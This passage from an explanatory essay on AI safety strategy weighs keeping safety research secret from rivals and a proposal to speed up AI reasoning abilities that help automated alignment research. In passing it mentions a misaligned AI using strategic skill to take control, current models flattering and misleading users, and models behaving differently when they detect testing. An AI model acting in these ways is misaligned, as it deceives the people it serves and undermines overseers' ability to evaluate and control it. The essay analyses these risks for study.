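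RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI starts to improve much faster. However, keeping a lead in safety methods leaves the rival running less safe systems in the meantime, and the leader shares the risk if those systems can cause an accident that crosses borders.

Secrecy is also difficult because much of the research is already public. In every year since 2017 for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data, American AI safety researchers coauthored more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country. Governments' decisions about what to share can therefore affect only part of what reaches a rival, and much of what reaches a rival has little military value.

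### Speeding up only the abilities that help safety

In 2026, some AI safety researchers proposed deliberately speeding up the abilities that automated alignment research needs most. One is conceptual reasoning, which means thinking well about questions with no answer to check against, as in philosophy. They want AI systems to be able to take over safety research before systems with more dangerous abilities arrive. The researchers behind one version think handing over the work would be safer with less capable models, so they want those models to be good at safety research early. They accept that some general acceleration of AI capabilities might be unavoidable.

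In another version, researchers would make AI better at strategy. An AI system might then recognise that building a more powerful successor was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. But this works only if the system is aligned, because a misaligned one could use the same skill to take control.

The main objection is that AI development needs many of the same abilities as safety research. Engineers have to choose between vague ideas and judge results when no test can settle the question. Training a model on one kind of reasoning often improves other kinds. For example, models trained on logic puzzles have got better at unrelated mathematics problems.

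Suppose that dangerous AI is six years away and that researchers complete one unit of safety work a year, or six in total. After two years, better AI doubles their pace. If the better AI also brings dangerous AI forward by one year, they complete 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 units. If it brings dangerous AI forward by two years, they complete six, the same as without it, and if by three years, only four. Work that AI can't speed up, perhaps including treaty negotiations, has less time in all three cases.

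Supporters can reply that a small research group is unlikely to speed up companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. That may be true, but it is in some tension with their hope that the group can make large improvements in conceptual reasoning that those companies have missed. If the improvements are easy to find and useful for both safety and capability research, companies will probably copy them.

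Automated alignment research may also need more trustworthy models rather than better reasoning. People have to be able to trust an AI system, however capable it is, and current models still flatter users and sometimes mislead them. The critics suspect that conceptual reasoning will improve anyway as models grow, but that trustworthiness may not. They would rather work on problems such as models behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested, because progress there seems less likely to speed up AI in general.

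Experiments could help settle this disagreement. Researchers could train a model to reason better about philosophy, then measure how much it improves at both alignment research and ordinary AI development, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. If it improved equally at both, the training would have no advantage for safety. A larger improvement in alignment research would support the proposal, as long as companies couldn't easily adapt the same training to AI development.
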